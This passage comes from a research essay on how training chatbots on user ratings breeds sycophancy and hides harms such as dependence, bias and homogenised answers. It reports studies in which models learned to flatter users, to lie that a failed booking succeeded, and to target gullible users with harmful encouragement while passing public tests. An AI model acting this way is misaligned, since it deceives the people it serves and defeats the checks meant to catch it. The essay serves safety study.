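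The threshold also differs between prompts. If the primary reward is only 0.02 higher for the candid answer, the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward once user approval has more than about 7% of the weight. A company can check a spreadsheet formula by running it but has no comparable check for advice about a quarrel with a sister, so a weight that is safe for formulas may still produce flattery about family quarrels.

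### What raters reward

Researchers had connected sycophancy with human ratings before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now obsolete. They asked for comments on a text with and without a remark that the user liked it or had written it, questioned the assistants' correct answers, suggested wrong ones, and attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants consistently shifted their answers to suit the user. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

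To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's pairwise comparisons on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The effects were modest, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

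Training against these preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model repeated users' mistakes less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, it repeated them more often, and its comments on users' texts became more biased.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes sycophancy worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible model, that share changes by

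p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over answers that endorse the belief, and *m*₀ is the same average over answers that don't. In the table above, at a weight of 50%, *m*₁ is about 3.5 times *m*₀. With *p* at 10%, the formula gives a rise of 18 percentage points, to 28%, which matches the table. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so the rise is small.

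When the drift penalty is strong, sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of the starting answers endorse the belief. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, while the correcting answers all score 1. With β at 1, the share of endorsing answers falls slightly, to 48%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 97%, because the model learns to produce the rare answer that scores 5. A company that looks only at average rewards would miss this increase.

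Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to comparisons between an answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, endorsing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them are positive. Raters can therefore favour the endorsing answer in most pairs, and correction can still get the higher average reward. For example, if raters prefer the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but prefer the correction 95% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and the reward slightly favours correction.

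They then measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

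On most questions the reward models favoured the truth, which is reassuring in one way. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that sycophancy is built into preference training, because a choice between two answers can't fully separate "better" from "more agreeable". It also argues, correctly, that more data of the same kind won't help. But the measurements suggest that the bias varies from question to question, and it may also vary with the rater.

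Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training will produce more sycophancy when users rate the answers to their own prompts than when independent annotators rate them. A user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to put it in her prompt and then prefer the answer that shares it, whereas an annotator may not hold that belief.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy worse is β · log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative. In the invented example at a weight of 50%, the penalty is 0.025, which equals the flattering answer's lead. The method needs a reliable detector of answers that endorse false beliefs, which is hard to build because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support the belief through what it leaves out.

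### Sycophancy before preference training

Much sycophancy may come from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. A second measured agreement with the user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. A third measured habits in personal advice, such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance.

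| Test and model | Pretrained only (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
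| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In personal advice, nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example answers. OLMo 3's largest rise on opinions came from a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and uses no human ratings.

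These results weaken the case against preferences but don't settle it. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models' sycophancy may have passed into the examples. They also found that preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families. They didn't study a thumbs reward from a live product.

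In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at various stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but this behavior appeared after every kind of later training. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found high rates of it in pretrained models. The difference may come from the tests, since pretrained models often produce garbled conversations. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that removing user feedback would remove sycophancy.

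### Training that targets gullible users

A model can also learn to mislead only the users who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on feedback from other language models, which played the users and rated its answers. After each round, they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to fine-tune the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected ratings of the new version.

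They built four settings in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
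- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only a small share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the text no longer called them gullible.

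Two remedies largely failed. Mixing standard safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

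Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't reliably help either, because the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

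The researchers designed these settings to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often it happens in real products. But they show that a model trained with a simple method can learn to identify the few users who reward bad advice. Using annotators partly protects against this because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation she rates.

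### What to check before release

These results suggest several checks for any update that changes how a company uses feedback. The first is a sycophancy test that uses pairs of prompts differing only in what the user believes or wants. For example, the model comments on the same short story twice, once after the user says she wrote it and once after she says she didn't. Its judgement of the story should barely change.

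One test of this kind isn't enough. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah compared three supposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations. The types produced such similar text that a classifier could identify them only 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. A company should therefore run separate tests for whether the model gives in to objections, agrees with users' opinions, praises their work and takes their side in a dispute. It should also test whether the model accepts a valid correction, because training against sycophancy may make it stubborn.

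The company needs to test enough prompts to detect a real increase in sycophancy. Suppose the old model is sycophantic on 12% of prompts and the new one on 17%. With 100 prompts for each model, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, so the company could easily miss the increase. With 1,000 prompts for each, the margin is about three points.

The company should also train the same update without the user signal and compare the two models. Meta did this with its heart reward, which is how it could see that the chatbot had learned to say goodbye. Without this comparison, the company can see that the new model flatters more but can't tell which change caused it. The comparison requires an extra training run, which is expensive for a large model, but the company can try it on a smaller model first.

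Average results can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model gives harmful encouragement in 1% of conversations. The new model does so in 60% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, and still in 1% with everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about 11 with harmful encouragement instead of 5, a difference that could be due to chance, but 500 conversations with the vulnerable users alone would include about 300.

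A company usually has no list of vulnerable users, but it can separately sample conversations about drugs, family conflict, delusions or emotional dependence. The samples should come from the same kind of conversations the model was trained on, as Williams and colleagues recommend, because a public test may not contain the cues the model has learned to recognise. Outsiders can't easily run this check because they don't have the conversations.

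Some effects take longer to appear than a short A/B test lasts. The company could keep a random group of users on the old model for a month, then ask people in both groups whether a specific piece of advice had worked out. The man who sent the angry message to his sister may rate the chatbot's answer differently after she replies. Asking whether users still like the chatbot wouldn't be enough, because flattery may keep them coming back. A company that removes users' identities from their ratings can still run this survey if it recruits volunteers who agree to be contacted.

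Finally, someone has to be able to stop a launch because the model seems wrong, even when the numbers look good. Testers should record their concerns before they see the A/B results, so that they don't dismiss those concerns because the results are good. If several testers report that a model seems wrong, the company can delay the launch for a few days and write a test for what concerned them. Testers will sometimes be mistaken, and delays have drawbacks, but delaying a personality update by a few days does little harm compared with releasing a sycophantic model to ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week at the time.

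### What companies changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new models before release, and explain known limitations when it announces updates. In its first statement, it said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help if users change their minds about flattery over time, but not if they keep enjoying it.

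The measured results have mostly improved. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones in early tests with real users. Only OpenAI could have run that second test, so its figures are in effect the company's own.

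Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. It also studied conversations in which people ask for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*. The company wrote synthetic training examples based on relationship advice, and the rate halved in Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that a company can correct a specific weakness once it has measured it.

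Independent results look worse for the companies. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* listed sycophancy rates of 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, 53% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and 34% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 therefore did worse than GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused the scandal, although the page doesn't show which version of GPT-4o it covers. The test apparently used only 100 items, but a gap of 19 percentage points is probably too large to be chance. Scores from different sycophancy tests can't be treated as measuring the same thing.

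Newer releases go through broader checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model, though OpenAI introduced them mainly because of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI also used difficult examples drawn from real conversations, and reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's mental-health tests for an earlier model checked whether an answer broke company policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the user. Such tests can pass an answer that follows every rule but tells the user what he wants to hear.

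### Whether the feedback was at fault

A defender of user feedback could say that OpenAI gave the thumbs reward too much weight and failed to test for the resulting sycophancy. A good deal supports this view. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, and it says its primary reward had previously kept sycophancy in check. In the invented example, the candid answer wins whenever the thumbs reward's weight is below 44%. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can become sycophantic without any thumbs reward.

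But the weight on users' approval can make the flattering answer win only because users rate it above the candid one. Lowering that weight also helps least when the company's other rewards score the two answers almost the same, which is common in personal advice. Better testing doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Williams and colleagues' model passed the public tests.

Three experiments would help separate the explanations.

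| Experiment | Result if weighting was the problem | Result if the ratings were the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same update with several weights on the thumbs reward | Some weight makes answers more useful without adding sycophancy | Sycophancy rises whenever the weight is large enough to help |
| Have users and independent annotators rate the same answers, and train a reward model on each set | The users' reward model favours agreement no more often | The users' reward model favours agreement more often |
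| Ask users to rate the same advice immediately and a month later | Flattering answers keep about the same lead | Flattering answers lose much of their lead |

The second experiment would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. A company should analyse each experiment by topic, because the results will probably vary. A sensible weight and a good test may well be enough for spreadsheet formulas and code, where users soon find out whether an answer works. For advice about relationships or a business plan, I expect the ratings themselves to be a large part of the problem. OpenAI could run the first experiment on the April 2025 update with data it presumably still has.

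## Harms that ratings of single answers miss

Users are good at noticing when a chatbot's faults make it less useful to them. If it insults a user, lectures her, gets her company's name wrong or refuses to explain how to kill weeds, she knows at once and can click thumbs-down. She can also judge advice that she can try immediately, such as a way to clear a paper jam. A company that ignored these complaints would have a worse product.

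Ratings can also catch serious harm if the user notices it before rating the answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to look for signs of harm in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with regret, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users with a new false belief didn't know that anything had gone wrong, unlike those who regretted an action.

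A rating therefore works best when the answer being rated has already harmed the user and she recognises the harm. It works badly for harm to other people, harm that comes later, harm the user can't detect, harm that builds up over many conversations, and harm that exists only as a pattern across many answers.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

A man who asks a chatbot to write a cold message to his sister can rate the draft, but she can't, and she may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. If the chatbot takes his side, he is even less likely to think of her when he rates it.

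In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

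Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four such quarrels, then read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The table compares people who got support with people who got criticism.

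| | First imagined quarrel (804 people) | Second imagined quarrel (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Willingness to repair meant participants' agreement that they should apologise, do something to improve matters or change their own behaviour. In the live chat it fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a modest effect, but one that came from a single conversation. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

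Participants nevertheless rated the supportive answers 9–15% higher in quality. Many called them "objective" or "fair", though in an exploratory analysis these answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view. In the second experiment, some participants believed a human had written the answer and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less, but its answers influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't mean an answer had little effect on the user.

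The experiments behind these results had no neutral answer for comparison. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody checked who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured intentions, so we don't know how many relationships suffered. None of this changes the finding about ratings, which is that people preferred the answers that made them less willing to make amends, even in the imagined quarrels, where outsiders agreed that they should.

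Real conversations contain similar judgements of absent people. Sharma and colleagues also studied 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, most of which users hadn't rated. They found 7,883 with a moderate or severe risk that the user would adopt Claude's moral judgement in place of their own. These judgements were most often about someone in the user's life. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and users rarely pushed back.

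To learn about harm to outsiders, a company has to hear from them. It could accept complaints from anyone, including people without an account. Complaints would work fairly well when the outsider has the text, as when a chatbot falsely accuses a named person of a crime and somebody publishes the answer. They would work badly for the sister. Even if she suspected a chatbot, the company could check her complaint only by finding and reading her brother's chat, and a useful reply might reveal what he had said about her. Somebody could also file a complaint to spy on a former partner.

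A study could avoid this by recruiting both people in a quarrel, with their consent, and asking each what happened after the chatbot gave its advice. The payments needn't be large, since Cheng and colleagues paid $4 for a 20-minute session in their live-chat experiment. Recruitment would be the hard part, because two people who will join a study together are probably on better terms than a man and the sister he wants to cut off. The study would therefore tend to miss the worst cases.

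### Harm that appears later

Most users rate an answer soon after reading it, so when the answer is advice, they have to predict how well the advice will work. The answer influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making the user too optimistic about the advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot that could see the full details of three products while the shopper could not. They scored the outcome 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her need. If the product did meet her need, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score was 1.

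Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), but none of the three televisions has it. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one has 8K, she buys it. Assuming, for illustration, that she is 90% confident in the claim, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but her actual score is −1. The false answer therefore looks better by 0.8 if she rates the chatbot when the chat ends, while the honest answer looks better by 1 if she rates it after unpacking the television.

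In a simplified form of their argument, the two ratings correspond to two averages:

rating now: Σ b(s) · U(s, a)

rating in hindsight: Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

Here *a* is what the shopper decides to do, *s* is a possible state of the world (the television has 8K or it doesn't), and *U* is the score of that decision in that state. The average taken now uses *b*, the shopper's beliefs after talking to the chatbot. The average taken in hindsight uses *P*, the probabilities in a simulation that doesn't use the chatbot's claims. The chatbot can raise the first average by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the second only by getting her to make a better decision. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulation's errors.

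Liang and colleagues turned this into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each chat, a simulated shopper made a decision, learned how it turned out, and then judged the chatbot. For comparison, they trained the same chatbot on judgements made before the shopper knew the outcome. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated the shoppers and their judgements, and the chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters. When training used immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the real outcomes got worse, until shoppers would on average have been better off buying nothing.

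They then tested the two chatbots on 200 people. Participants chatted with a chatbot, decided whether to buy a product and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their need, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
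| Average outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots on immediate ratings would have judged them about equal. Those ratings were significantly related to how well people did in the group that used the second chatbot, but not in the group that used the first. Training in hindsight also helped slightly outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the model trained this way scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate judgements.

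Shopping suits this method unusually well because participants found out within minutes whether the television had 8K. Nobody can simulate with much confidence how a sister will react to a message, or how her brother will feel about it in ten years. Training on simulated outcomes does not reward the chatbot for overselling, but if the simulation wrongly predicts that families soon get over cold messages, the training will still produce bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

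The alternative is to wait for the real outcome. A company can send the kind of delayed survey that would have helped after the GPT-4o update, or use outcome data such as returned goods and deleted code. Outcome data is easy to use when the company already has it, as Cursor does when programmers delete code. But a chatbot company has no record of most outcomes of its advice, because doctors, employers, courts and tax offices hold those records. Users would have good reason to object if the company started collecting them.

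Waiting for feedback also makes it harder to identify the cause of a harm. A user whose business fails in March may have read 300 answers about it since October and also received advice from her accountant and family. Even if she can identify the bad answer, the AI company may have replaced the model that wrote it. Delayed feedback will therefore probably be more useful for testing the company's methods than for daily training.

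### Harm the user can't detect

In some cases, waiting doesn't help because the user never learns that the answer was flawed. A woman who doesn't know Portuguese asks a chatbot to write a letter in it and can't tell that the result is rude. A tenant can't tell that his new contract lacks a clause he needs. If nothing goes wrong, he may never find out that he was at risk.

The woman with the letter has no opinion on its manners, so her thumbs-up tells us nothing about them. False beliefs can be a worse problem for ratings, because a misled user may be grateful. In the 1.5 million conversations they studied, Sharma and colleagues found severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. The most common cause was Claude agreeing with the user too readily, sometimes by answering a theory about persecution with "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely invented things outright. In about 50 cases, users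 had come to believe elaborate theories and had apparently acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending hostile messages. Most still believed the theory when the conversation ended, and one told Claude, "you've opened my eyes".

Sharma and colleagues measured the risk that a conversation could distort what a user believes, replace her values with Claude's, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to express her values. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of these risks received more thumbs-up than average. This held across topics, so it doesn't happen merely because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

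This result doesn't show that users prefer to be misled, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A language model also classified which conversations were risky, and it made mistakes. People may disagree with its standard too, since not everyone would call it harm when a user is content to let a chatbot plan their week. Still, the result means that a company can't treat a lack of thumbs-down ratings as evidence that its chatbot isn't misleading users.

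A better reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into this sort of answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The answers it picked were risky about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been. This is better than the user ratings would suggest, but a reward model meant to protect users should have picked risky answers less often than chance.

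Experts can detect some problems that users can't. For example, a lawyer can check a contract, or a Portuguese speaker can check a letter in Portuguese. But serious problems are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 contains one, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100. At five minutes each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, and lawyers' time is expensive. Reviewers would also have to read many private conversations.

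Sharma and colleagues reduced both problems by having a model search the conversations and summarise them in groups, so researchers mostly read descriptions of patterns. They warn that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. A company can test for problems that experts already know about without using private data. The lawyer can write 50 requests for contracts that each need a particular clause, and the company can run every new model on them. Those tests won't find problems the lawyer didn't think of, so the company still needs to examine some real conversations.

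### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a bad day at work, it answers kindly, and she rightly clicks thumbs-up. If she confides in it every night for a year and gradually stops phoning her friends, no single answer caused the change, and each one may still deserve its rating.

The best-known attempt to measure such effects is a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned a personal or impersonal subject for the daily chat, or let the participant choose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with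 other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month than those who spent less, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The analysis adjusted for each person's scores near the start, which makes these results more convincing. But participants chose how long to chat, so becoming lonelier may have led some of them to chat more. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

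The random assignments allow firmer comparisons. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less dependent than people who typed. Those who had personal conversations were also less dependent than those who chose their own subject. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations, on subjects such as the history of technology, were associated with more dependence. If that result holds up, a company that looks for dependence only in emotional conversations will miss some of it.

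The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. The researchers used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. They then followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of the signs appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations, or in none, for most of these users. A small number of users had them in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would barely reflect.

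Ratings and usage figures can easily make dependence look like satisfaction. People who sent hearts to Meta's chatbot were more likely to come back, but users who are dependent on a chatbot also come back.

Repeated questionnaires can distinguish the two, but they are expensive and slow. OpenAI and MIT paid $100 to each person who finished the trial, about $98,000 in total, and waited a month for the results. They had recruited 2,539 people, so more than 60% didn't complete it. The results would overstate dependence among ordinary users if people who grew bored with ChatGPT were more likely to leave, and understate it if people who grew uneasy about their own use were more likely to leave. Surveys inside the product, such as the one in which Phang and colleagues collected 4,076 responses, depend on volunteers, as thumbs ratings do.

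The privacy problem is harder to avoid. To see that a woman has talked to a chatbot every night since January, someone has to connect those conversations to one person. OpenAI did this with internal user identifiers, but limited the intrusion by storing only the classifiers' labels and having nobody read the conversations. Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, which protects users better but can't show whether the same person keeps coming back. I think the best compromise is to follow volunteers who understand what the company will record. Phang and colleagues also believe users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Volunteers won't be typical, but a company can at least compare those who received different versions of its model.

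Even these records can't fully explain why a user changed. Phang and colleagues found a few users whose conversations became more emotional over time, but they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those users' lives had caused this. The woman may have stopped phoning her friends because she moved to another city.

### Patterns across many answers

Some harms show up only when many answers are compared. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 reference letters, half for men and half for women. The word "brilliant" appears in 60% of the men's letters and 30% of the women's. Every letter is warm, accurate and well written, and every user clicks thumbs-up. A manager who reads a letter calling Anna "diligent and reliable" has no reason to complain, because she never sees what the chatbot would have written if Anna were a man.

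Someone who has all the letters can find the problem at once. The gap is 30 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 500) = 0.03

or 3 points. The gap is ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 36 points.

Collecting more ratings, or more detailed ones, wouldn't reveal the gap. In these letters, "brilliant" appears 300 times for men and 150 times for women. If it appeared 225 times for each instead, the total would still be 450, and the average rating would be the same as long as raters like the word equally well in a man's letter and a woman's. Training that maximises the average rating therefore wouldn't favour the equal version. If some users did mark letters down for lacking "brilliant", the chatbot would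 learn to call everyone brilliant, which would close the gap but make the letters worthless.

The gap could also have more than one cause. Perhaps the men's letters were mostly for research posts and the women's for office jobs, and managers had described the candidates differently. To rule out such differences, the company can take 500 sets of facts and request two letters for each, changing only the name and pronouns. Any consistent gap then comes from the chatbot's response to those changes. This test costs little, and it uses no private data if the candidates are invented. But invented requests may leave out habits that matter in real ones. For example, managers may describe women more modestly, and the chatbot may exaggerate the difference.

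As with sycophancy tests, detecting smaller differences takes larger samples. With 1,000 letters, a gap of 3 points would be no larger than its standard error. The company also has to decide in advance which words to test. If it checks 1,000 words that the chatbot uses equally for men and women, about 50 will show a statistically significant gap by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Checking whether a model serves two groups equally well in real conversations raises a privacy problem, because it requires knowing which users belong to which group. A reference letter usually reveals a person's gender through pronouns, but a request for tax advice doesn't reveal the user's religion or whether she is disabled. According to Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT doesn't even collect its users' gender. The company therefore has to ask people or guess from their names and chats. Guesses can be wrong, and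 many people would dislike them even if they were accurate. Asking volunteers is better, and an outside researcher could hold their answers so that the company sees only the results for each group.

Sameness is another harm that appears only when answers are compared. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers who didn't know how the stories had been written found those that used GPT-4's ideas more creative and enjoyable on average, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote unaided, so readers as a group got less variety.

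Training on ratings can increase this sameness even when people's tastes are almost evenly divided. Suppose a model initially gives half its users one wedding toast and half another, and 52.5% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first toast's score is then 0.1 higher. With the drift penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT (β = 0.02), the best possible model under this objective multiplies the first toast's odds by exp(0.1 ÷ 0.02), or about 148, so more than 99% of users get that toast. The average rating rises very slightly, but guests who attend several weddings a year start to hear the same jokes again.

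A company can measure how similar a model's answers are without any user data, by giving the model the same prompt 1,000 times and calculating how often two randomly chosen answers share the same main idea. If the model suggests The Rolling Pin to 400 of 1,000 people who want a name for a bakery, two randomly chosen people will both get that name about 16% of the time. If the model spread its suggestions evenly over 100 names, two people would get the same name only 1% of the time. This test requires only computing time and some effort to decide what counts as the same idea. To learn whether people's finished work is becoming more alike, researchers would need the work itself, because users edit the model's answers and some ignore them.

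A high figure isn't always bad. Everyone who asks how to add up a spreadsheet column should get much the same formula, and the bakers may not mind sharing a name if they live in different towns. The company has to decide where variety matters before it can set a target for it. The bakers' ratings won't help with that decision, because each baker saw only one list of names.

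## Why averaged ratings do not settle contested questions

People ask chatbots contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ, not because some have made a mistake. One example is whether to legalise assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a terminally ill person to end their life. A chatbot asked for its view could argue for legalising it, argue against it, or set out the main arguments without taking a side. People who know the same facts will still disagree about which answer is best, because they give different weight to personal choice, the protection of vulnerable people and the sanctity of life.

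### Disagreement as noise

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the supporting answer to the opposing one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 0.41. It assumes that everyone shares that gap and that the other 40 chose differently by chance. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats raters as interchangeable.

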